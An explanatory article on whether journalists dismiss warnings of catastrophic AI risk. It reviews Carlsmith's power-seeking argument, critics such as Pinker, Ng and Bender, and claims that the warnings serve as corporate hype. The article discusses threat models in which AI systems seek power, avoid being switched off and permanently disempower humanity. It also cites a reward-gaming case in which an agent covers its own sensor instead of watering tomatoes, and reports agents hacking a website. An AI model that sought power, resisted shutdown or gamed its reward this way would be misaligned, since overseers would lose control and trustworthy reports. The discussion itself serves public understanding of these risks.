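# Do journalists dismiss catastrophic AI risk? The complaint by safety researchers and the evidence for it

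## What exactly are safety researchers complaining about?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause deaths, or a loss of human control, on a very large scale. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many people who study these risks say that journalists dismiss warnings about them as science fiction, company publicity or cult belief, and rarely address the arguments. Critics reply that journalists are supposed to doubt large claims from a rich industry, and that the press has, if anything, given predictions of doom too much coverage.

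*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) finds that people on both sides of the dispute use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists worried about AI. This makes the dispute worse, because a columnist who shows that AI will not wipe out humanity has not ruled out an engineered pandemic that kills fifty million people.

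### The argument in brief

Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to disaster. One runs through human misuse, for instance a terrorist group that builds a weapon with an AI system's help. They cite an experiment in which a system designed to find medicines turned out thousands of potential chemical weapons once researchers repurposed it. The fight over press coverage is mostly about the other route, in which people lose control of the AI systems themselves. Joe Carlsmith set out that case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and it boils down to five steps:

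1. Developers will become able to build AI systems that beat the best people at work that confers power (science, strategy, persuasion) and that carry out plans of their own.
2. Profit and rivalry will push developers to build such systems.
3. Building a system with the right aims is much harder than building one with wrong aims that still looks good enough to deploy.
4. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so some systems with wrong aims will seek power over people.
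5. People will fail to take control back from systems that out-plan them, and the loss will be permanent.

Step 3 rests partly on small laboratory cases. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) describes one in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Step 4, known as instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Carlsmith includes one further premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which a few philosophers deny.

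Carlsmith put a rough probability on each premise, given the ones before it, and arrived at about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Six premises at 60% each (an illustration, not his figures) multiply to just under 5%. So somebody can find every step more likely than not, think disaster improbable, and still want governments to act, because a 5% chance of losing everything is a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher whose writing started much of this debate, is far more certain. He wrote in *Time* that if somebody builds an AI cleverer than any human, the probable outcome is the death of "literally everyone on Earth". A reporter who hears "AI could kill us all" may be hearing either claim, and the two need different treatment.

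Expert opinion does not settle which of them is closer to the truth. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, they treat loss of control as a scenario worth analysing and warn that experts differ widely on how likely it is.

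### Who is worried, and the sentence they signed

Safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control or aligned with human aims. Some work at the companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others work in government institutes, universities or nonprofits. Much of the early thinking came from the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has supplied a large share of the money. The groups overlap, and critics think readers should be told. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes coverage for leaving out how much these two communities shape the discussion. But many people who worry about AI belong to neither. Newspapers call all of them "doomers", a usually pejorative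 word for someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, *Fortune* covered it under the headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The subject reached the front pages on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of names on the *Statement on AI Risk* begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe also signed. The organisers confirmed each name by email or in person, according to the Center's *AI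 Extinction Statement Press Release*.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was short because a menu of thirty proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The signatories also disagreed about what the danger would look like. The brevity helped the statement get wide coverage, but it left reporters with a claim and a list of names and no argument, so they wrote about the names.

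Much of the first day's reporting was factual. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories and led with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the one-sentence warning in full and explained its preamble. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, an obvious question given that executives of the leading AI companies had signed it.

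### The complaint and its three forms

Shakeel Hashim makes the complaint forcefully in *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 published by Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the news business. Hashim is a journalist and the grants director of Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. He says most journalists respond to the subject of AGI (AI that matches or outdoes people across a wide range of mental work) with "an eyeroll and a scoff", dismissing it as a marketing stunt or a fantasy. He compares this with newsrooms' half-hearted coverage of climate science in the decades after James Hansen's 1988 testimony to the US Senate. He asks reporters to explore what would follow if AI companies succeed in building AGI, though he acknowledges that believers in AGI could be wrong, as earlier believers were.

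Hashim is milder in conversation. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, he called journalists' doubts about AGI "a very justified skepticism", because technologists have promised to change the world many times and have often talked nonsense. His narrower worry is that reporters who think the talk of AGI is all marketing misread a sincere belief, and will be unprepared if it comes true. This is the version of the complaint that deserves an answer. Journalists can address it without agreeing with the technologists, even in a sceptical article.

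Hashim's evidence is his own impression of his trade at the end of 2024, and he gives no count. A few months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein wrote that people in AI laboratories and in government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) with the writer Max Read then discussed whether such talk was part of a hype cycle. Hashim is mostly talking about step 1 of the argument, and a journalist who thinks AGI is a sales pitch has no reason to consider step 4.

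The hostile treatment that people complain of comes in three forms. The science-fiction charge is that AI catastrophe is a story borrowed from films and novels. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the field's best-known teachers, described takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction" in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter to readers of his newsletter. The hype charge is that the warnings serve AI companies by making their products look powerful. In the week of the 2023 statement, the linguist Emily Bender tweeted that "the AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, and that the public should pull off the mask, as in *Scooby-Doo*. The cult charge is that belief in AI catastrophe is best explained as religion or group conformity. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, from the newsletter Pessimists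 Archive, compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass death from overpopulation in 1968. The newsletter also calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist".

None of these critics is a newsroom reporter. Ng and Bender are academics by training, and Pessimists Archive publishes commentary. This weakens the complaint about journalists, since some of the language that most offends safety researchers comes from other experts whom the press quotes.

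The type of article also matters. A news report should accurately describe who claimed what and include a fair sample of those who disagree, but the reporter need not decide who is right. Readers can still interpret the same report differently. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor in chief of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the interviewer said that Mecklin's colleague Sara Goudarzi had criticised the statement's signatories for sounding the alarm about technology they had built themselves. Mecklin disagreed, saying she had only reported that the statement existed and that some observers suspected it was a distraction. One of those observers was Bender, whose tweet Goudarzi had cited. Neither reading was unreasonable, because a writer can be neutral in every sentence and still give readers a slanted impression through the choice of quotations.

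One complaint is that a profile can be fair to a person who fears AI catastrophe without testing whether the fear is justified. Filan has noticed that magazine profiles of people such as the AI researcher Katja Grace or Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, tend to be sympathetic about their sincerity, while the politics pages had almost nothing on which presidential candidate would handle the danger better. One such opinion column did appear a few days after he said so. He compared this with coverage of Christians who expect the Second Coming, whom a magazine may describe kindly although no columnist asks whether Harris or Trump would bring it on sooner. Hashim agreed that many journalists treat AI researchers' beliefs as "kooky interesting ideas".

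Book reviewers have a stricter duty, because they are reviewing the book's argument. Someone reading a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, could fairly expect to learn the book's argument. Opinion columnists have the most freedom. They can be partisan and rude, but they should give reasons for their views.

### Telling dismissal from disagreement

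Dismissal here means rejecting a claim without stating its argument or naming a step in it that fails, whereas disagreement does both. Three questions help distinguish them. Does the article state the argument as its proponents would? Does it name a step the writer rejects and explain why? Does the writer examine the reassuring view as hard as the alarming one? These questions don't concern tone, so a polite article can be dismissive and a sarcastic one can be fair disagreement.

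Thorstad's paper passes easily. He opens with Carlsmith's premises in nearly Carlsmith's words, lists several places where a critic might object, and chooses the inference in step 4. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that agents won't necessarily pursue it, because they have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many things, but he still would not rob a bank, since he also cares about fairness and other people. Wanting some power also doesn't imply seeking total power, which the catastrophe requires. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that AI systems will care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

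That is a real objection, and safety researchers can respond to it. Part of his support looks weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a chatbot from OpenAI, whether it would give all living humans tumours in order to speed up cancer research, and took its well-reasoned refusal as a sign that language models understand what people mean by an instruction. Just before this, he had conceded that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plans. A good answer in a chat shows that a model can say the right thing, but the dispute is about what a much more capable system would do. Readers can make this reply only because Thorstad said exactly which step he rejects and why.

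With a little work, objections from the popular press can also be set out as numbered premises. Swoboda and colleagues did this with the common charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. They looked for evidence of that effect and found none, and they suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. One co-author, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic may want to use the numbered premises to check the reasoning closely.

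Some critics say the test asks too much. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) in answer to people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They object that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the safety community. They are partly right, since Yudkowsky's version differs from Carlsmith's, but the core has been stable for years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) gives three premises, on incentives, imperfect control and power-seeking, and all three are recognisably Carlsmith's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's list onto a plainer one. A journalist could find the argument in an afternoon. A 600-word news story has no room for all of it, but one sentence on why some people are worried would be enough.

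The most common way to fail the test is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false because of where it came from. Ng's letter is an example. To explain the psychology of people who warn of extinction, he points to companies that want regulation to burden their competitors and entrepreneurs who use the danger of their product to excite investors. Even if all of this is true, it only shows why someone might issue the warning whether or not it was correct, and it doesn't refute any of the five steps.

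Motives matter when the evidence is somebody's word. Suppose that an executive who truly fears extinction would sign the 2023 statement with probability 0.8, and that one who does not would sign for the publicity with probability 0.4. The believer is then only twice as likely to sign. For a retired professor with nothing to sell, the second figure might be 0.1, making the believer eight times as likely to sign. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is standard probability.) Even then, the signature is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people are often mistaken. So the *Los Angeles Times* reasonably questioned Altman's signature, but had less reason to question Hinton's, since Hinton left Google in 2023 largely to speak freely about AI risk. The complainants' motives matter too: Hashim wants newsrooms to spend more on AI reporting and works for an organisation that funds it. Readers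 can check each step of an argument, however, without trusting the person who wrote it.

### A worked example: Casey Mock's sentence

In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's AI, the newsletter writer Casey Mock published an essay called "Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal". Mock argued that rationalists and effective altruists had spent years advertising AI as the hinge of history, so it was no surprise that the defence secretary now wanted to own it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, quoted him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and added his own argument that the warnings had enriched the companies. In the passage Marcus quotes, Mock says that the community's forecasts "have been, nearly without exception, wrong", and that this results from a way of thinking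 "closer to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction" than to research.

The fan-fiction line is a jibe. Yudkowsky did write a long Harry Potter story, which is not erotic and is mainly about scientific reasoning, but that has no bearing on whether step 3 is true. Emily Bender (2025) makes the same comparison more carefully in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. She admits that she means to be derisive, but she also argues that documents such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, are presented as non-fiction yet are coherent only to readers who already accept a whole imagined world. A defender could answer this claim about hidden assumptions by listing them. Bender does not say which assumption is false, so she passes only part of the test.

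Mock's joke contains a criticism. He thinks the forecasters could not foresee an impulsive official because they treat politics as stable and people as game pieces who respond sensibly to good arguments. The longer extracts in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) make it clear that this is his main point. He may well be right about the movement's political judgement, but it is an odd objection to the risk argument, because none of the steps requires officials to be sensible, and in step 2 they are expected not to be. A government that rushes to take control of a powerful system is closer to what people worried about AI risk predicted than to a refutation of it.

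The remaining claim, that the forecasts were wrong, can be checked, but not from the quoted passage, where Mock names no forecast and gives no date. Anyone who said that AGI would arrive by 2025 made a forecast that can fail, and a list of such forecasts with their outcomes would be useful. Carlsmith's forecast of 5% by 2070 cannot have failed by March 2026. Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superhuman AI, so the world's survival until then is no evidence for or against it. Despite its name-calling, Pessimists Archive therefore raises a fair question about the date by which he would admit that he was wrong if nothing had happened.

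Marcus does better than the man he quotes. He appended to his article a passage he had drafted in the summer of 2025 against the idea that AGI was two or three years off. It lists things language models could not then do reliably, including telling the time, following the rules of chess and planning. Each item is a reason to reject that forecast, and anyone can retest it on current models. He does not reject the worry itself, and he ends by saying that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time.

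## Why is the risk called science fiction, and what do researchers answer?

Reporters were not the first to call the risk science fiction. In January 2015, a magazine writer even accused fellow journalists of scaring the public with film plots, and people who worked on AI safety took the writer's side.

### Who laughed, and at what

After the Future of Life Institute brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for a closed conference and published a mild letter about making AI systems safe and useful, CNET and the BBC covered the letter under frightening headlines. Popular Science responded angrily with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its writer pointed out that neither story quoted anyone who had worked on the letter. Reporters kept relying on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI specialists, and on headlines that evoked killer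 androids.

The writer then spoke to the people the others had skipped. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm things down. He complained that the popular press focused on superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task), which was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was also unhappy about this. Selman gave a technical reason for doubt as well. Some problems grow exponentially harder as they get bigger, so extra computing power helps little. If each added variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. The article's tone is contemptuous, but it expresses disagreement rather than dismissal.

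Musk then promised $10 million for safety research, which the institute would hand out as grants, and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer added a note admitting they had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

In spring 2023, a journalist raised the risk and a government official dismissed it. The reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and she could not suppress a laugh.

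In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist*, the AI researcher David Krueger criticized his own profession for dismissing the risk. He had once assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he concluded that the reasons were mostly cultural and historical. AI had repeatedly failed to live up to the hype, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrow tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in his experience those researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

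Krueger is reporting his own experience, not survey results, and a belief with cultural causes can still be correct. But he also gives an argument that doesn't depend on malicious people or machines. He thinks many people might choose to deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. If twenty developers (an illustrative number, not Krueger's) each took that gamble once, they would together run about an 18% risk of killing everyone.

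When the one-sentence extinction statement came out at the end of May, someone asked the White House the question again. This time "no one laughed", according to the newsletter issue *AI 14*. The argument had not changed in those weeks, but famous scientists and company heads had endorsed its conclusion by signing the statement. That supports Krueger's view that much of the earlier scorn was social, though the later respect was presumably social too.

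Some journalists have dismissed the risk. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the writer of Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* called the extinction claims, as applied to present products, "laughable on their face", and told readers that Autocorrect would not exterminate humanity. Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, so the quality of today's chatbots doesn't refute his claim. The writer also scoffs at the hope that a big enough vocabulary database will ever turn into a mind. That might answer Coxon, because it disputes step 1 of Carlsmith's argument, that developers will become able to build such systems, but the writer gives no reason for it.

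Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* uses the label more gently. It calls putting a figure such as 10% on extinction "science fiction" because nobody can calculate the probability. It also says it would be unwise to discount the fear completely, given that OpenAI's agents had hacked the site Hugging Face that July. "Science fiction" here means an unquantified guess about the future, a fair description that many safety researchers would accept.

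### The best case for the charge

Careful critics argue that stories can distort people's judgement of AI catastrophe, not that it is false because films have shown it. A detailed scene often feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely that events will go exactly that way. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made a harsh version of the point in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who discuss AI extinction have cut themselves off from psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology, and rely on "the theater of the imagination". He said they begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another, but he didn't say in that passage which assumptions were dubious.

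Three years later, Pinker (2026) gave a good example in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, a scenario Scott Alexander co-wrote. In mid-2030 an AI system spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Any of these details could easily turn out differently. Most readers have also seen a film that helps them picture the scene, and according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the AI industry has taken advantage of the long history of stories about intelligent machines.

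Researchers reply that a scenario's resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and they were later built. Olaf Stapledon had poison gas wipe out the population of Europe in a novel of 1930, and that never happened. Since both weapons had appeared in fiction, a reader in 1931 who wanted to know which to fear would have had to ask about physics and chemistry. Carlsmith argues, without describing drones or sprays, that people would fail to take control back. That could happen in many ways, most of which have never appeared in a film, so the general claim could be right even if every detail of *AI 2027* is wrong.

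Pinker's complaint about long chains of assumptions applies to Carlsmith's argument, but Carlsmith's 5% estimate already accounts for the length of the chain. The complaint is a stronger objection to people who present a long chain and are nearly certain of its conclusion.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, has a more specific objection. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) mentions the Terminator films early on, then covers his argument seriously. Vermeer calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everybody's death. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but they found that all three routes require human action and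 that anyone attempting one would face severe constraints.

This objection applies to the last step of the argument, in which AI systems permanently defeat humanity. It is strongest against claims of extinction and much weaker against claims of catastrophes that leave survivors. A safety researcher could add that a system good at persuasion might get people to take the actions Vermeer has in mind. Krueger agrees with Vermeer that no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. Vermeer takes this as a reason to distrust the forecasts, but Krueger thinks people use it as an excuse to ignore them.

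### Dooms that did not arrive

Critics also appeal to history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists four earlier predictions of technological doom, none of which has ended civilisation: nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. The essay finds no popular dread of this kind during the Industrial Revolution and dates its arrival to the years after the First World War, when thinkers across the West began to expect that ever stronger weapons would destroy civilisation. It suggests that a common social pattern produces these fears, whatever the merits of any one of them, but concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction should be evaluated separately.

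*Existential Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites past fears that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. Its author says the fear of AI feels similar, but admits that this time prominent scientists share it, and feels obliged to keep an open mind.

The failure of past predictions is strong evidence against prophets who are nearly certain of doom, but very weak evidence against an estimate as low as Carlsmith's. If each of Palladium's four older dooms had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, independently of the others, there would still have been about a 66% chance that none of them did. If each had a 90% chance, that probability would have been one in ten thousand. The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

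Two of the four dooms are not over, either, since nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming. Fear of catastrophe has also sometimes led people to act. Palladium's author notes that interwar dread helped produce a treaty limiting warships, and credits some of the people who predicted disaster with foreseeing the bombing of cities, although they overestimated what it would achieve.

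*Will AI Kill Us All?*, an article in The American Conservative, begins with this kind of scepticism. Its writer hid under a school desk in nuclear drills as a child, and later heard that nuclear winter and then climate change would kill everyone, so claims that AI would do it within a decade sounded familiar. The writer then asked a chatbot how AI could plausibly cause human extinction and found a few of its answers "scarily plausible". A chatbot is an odd source to consult, but the question was the right one. It led the writer to the argument about badly specified objectives, which the track record of earlier predictions of doom cannot address.

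### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker is a public intellectual, not a reporter, so his opinions are not evidence of how newsrooms behave. His long quarrel with people who worry about AI is still useful because it includes both mockery and a precise objection.

Steven Pinker wrote sceptically about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and warned about the effects of a constant "drumbeat of doom". *A detailed critique* reproduces part of the passage. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey shows only a correlation, and how warnings affect people has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes the critic Phil Torres's reply that the chapter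 argued against "a small village of straw men".

In 2022, the argument shifted to language models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that he and Alexander were impressed by what GPT-3 could do, while Pinker and Marcus were more struck by its mistakes.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward zingers and dominance. He still called most of the catastrophe scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He also offered four arguments.

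The first objection is Pinker's, and it concerns the nature of intelligence. He says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull humans, clever humans and AI systems to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. If he is right, step 1 of Carlsmith's argument is in doubt, because a system that writes better code may not plan better than a government.

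Alexander answered on his blog that he needs nothing so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point models will be more intelligent than humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason to expect that just below the human level. He also recalls that in 2022 Marcus found that early models could not add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 did it easily.

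His other evidence suggests that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites research that finds something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI systems, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. He also borrows a joke from a 2017 paper, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. Size does have several dimensions, since a snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person.

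Alexander seems to have the stronger argument about a single scale of intelligence, since Pinker himself has described the *g* factor in humans, and abilities in AI systems have risen together. But a system's place on a general scale doesn't show whether it has a particular ability. The takeover argument needs specific ones, including strategy and persuasion against people who are resisting, and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of those. The common factor also doesn't answer Pinker's point about knowledge, since even a brilliant chemist has to run the experiment. A defender could reply that people have already published a great deal that nobody has put together, and that an AI system could run many experiments at once. Researchers could study how much of a takeover would have to wait for slow physical trials.

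A critic can also accept the single scale and still reject the conclusion. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* mentions his argument that intelligence has diminishing returns, which resembles Selman's point from 2015. A system might be far more intelligent than any human and still forecast next month's weather only slightly better.

Pinker also objects that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that they assume a system that pursues one goal obsessively. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised this part of the letter in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist", 2026). Safety researchers have long answered with instrumental convergence, which does not require a desire to dominate. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about this for years without showing that he knew the idea. His point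 about the single goal is better, and it is close to Thorstad's objection to the step about power-seeking.

Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly.

Alexander and Pinker also disagreed about manners. Alexander accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that the public should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologised for any unintended offence but denied ever having called Alexander names, saying that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. Both accounts could be accurate, because Alexander was also complaining about posts that Pinker had only shared. Alexander still called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable, and said it would be satisfying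 to read it aloud to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Pinker used "science fiction" as the first heading of his long reply in November. He remarks there that 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year, was only six weeks away. But the extinction scene he had just quoted takes place in 2030, and he notes himself that the median dates for *AI 2027* were later than 2027. His scepticism about Alexander's odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, is more persuasive. According to Robbins (2026), in the parody *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, he called such figures "moods with decimal points". A range that wide does suggest a feeling more than a calculation, but anyone who says the odds are much lower is also relying on a feeling, unless they show their working as Carlsmith did.

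Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker would rely on careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control, to guard against bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents. Alexander wants better safety research too, and an international agreement to slow AI development.

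## Are the warnings hype that serves AI companies?

Pinker and Alexander at least argued about whether AI systems could do what the warnings describe, while other critics in 2026 asked who makes money from the warnings. That was a natural question for a business reporter, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

### How a warning might sell a product

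The most persuasive version of the hype charge is that even sincere warnings can help sell AI. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College and has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, makes this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He says that AI companies need a lot of money, that their business model is still speculative, and that the investments will pay off only if people let AI into most of their working and private lives. Warnings that AI could wipe out civilisation help because they make it sound easily capable of everyday tasks such as handling email. Coxon had insisted in his resignation post that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends.

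Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour believes that Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who backed him up, mean what they say. He adds that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. People who think the technology is dangerous decide to build it before somebody less careful does, and the danger becomes a reason to invest.

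Warnings might also bring a company favourable rules. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun traces the tactic to 2019, when OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. He thinks the unstated message was that the technology deserved large investments and "privileged regulatory status". Some evidence suggests that AI companies want such rules. According to *A big week for AI denialism*, a July 2026 issue of Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, OpenAI had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models. Both companies compete with those models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open models as a category, and OpenAI signed a letter defending them.

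Thickstun thinks the warnings invite regulation that suits OpenAI, but an opinion column in The Indian Express, *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as an attempt to keep governments out of the way while the industry regulated itself. Either explanation could be right about a particular company, and its lobbying records would help to show which. But if someone accepts both at once, nothing the companies do could count as evidence against them.

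Warnings can also hurt the business. Big Technology points out that they had prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations, and concludes that as marketing they are "a massive failure". The effect on a company's value could go either way. Suppose that a warning added 10% to the value but also created a one-in-five chance of a pause that would halve it. The company would end up about 1% worse off. (These figures are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result.)

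### Marcus and the own goal

Marcus directs his version of this argument mainly at people outside the companies. In March 2026 he argued that those who shouted loudest about imminent AGI had wanted to slow AI down but had sped it up. In his account, by saying that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. The companies then grew rich on a promise they had not kept, and the government tried to seize the technology. Marcus also worries that the public will have stopped listening by the time real AGI arrives.

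Marcus's account is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect, which would require estimating how much money would have gone into AI without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues had found no sign of such an effect. The history of the companies supports him better than the publicity does. Amodei and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI was neglecting safety. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the front runners in the race to AGI were all "AI Safety companies" and that the safety community had created the race.

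This argument should make safety researchers uncomfortable, but it assumes they were sincere and gives no reason to think the danger is smaller. If the warnings did intensify competition, that seems to strengthen step 2 of Carlsmith's argument, which is that profit and rivalry will push developers to build dangerous systems.

### People with nothing to sell

Alexander answered the charge in October 2026 in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false" because experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and because the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He is a party to the dispute, and one of his examples, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* with him. But his evidence is mostly dates and jobs, which a reporter can look up.

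Alexander's first examples are Hinton and Bengio, who he says had no affiliation with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, so Bengio, an academic, is the better example. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, now runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Three people prove little, but if the warnings were hype, we would expect them from the one with a company to promote. LeCun instead offers reassurance, which can also be profitable for someone who sells AI.

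Some people who warn have also put their own money at risk. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would have kept quiet about the danger, or at least secured his shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Alex Turner's resignation does not belong with these, although Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* mentions him alongside Coxon. He left Google DeepMind over "killer drones", which is a worry about what people will do with AI.

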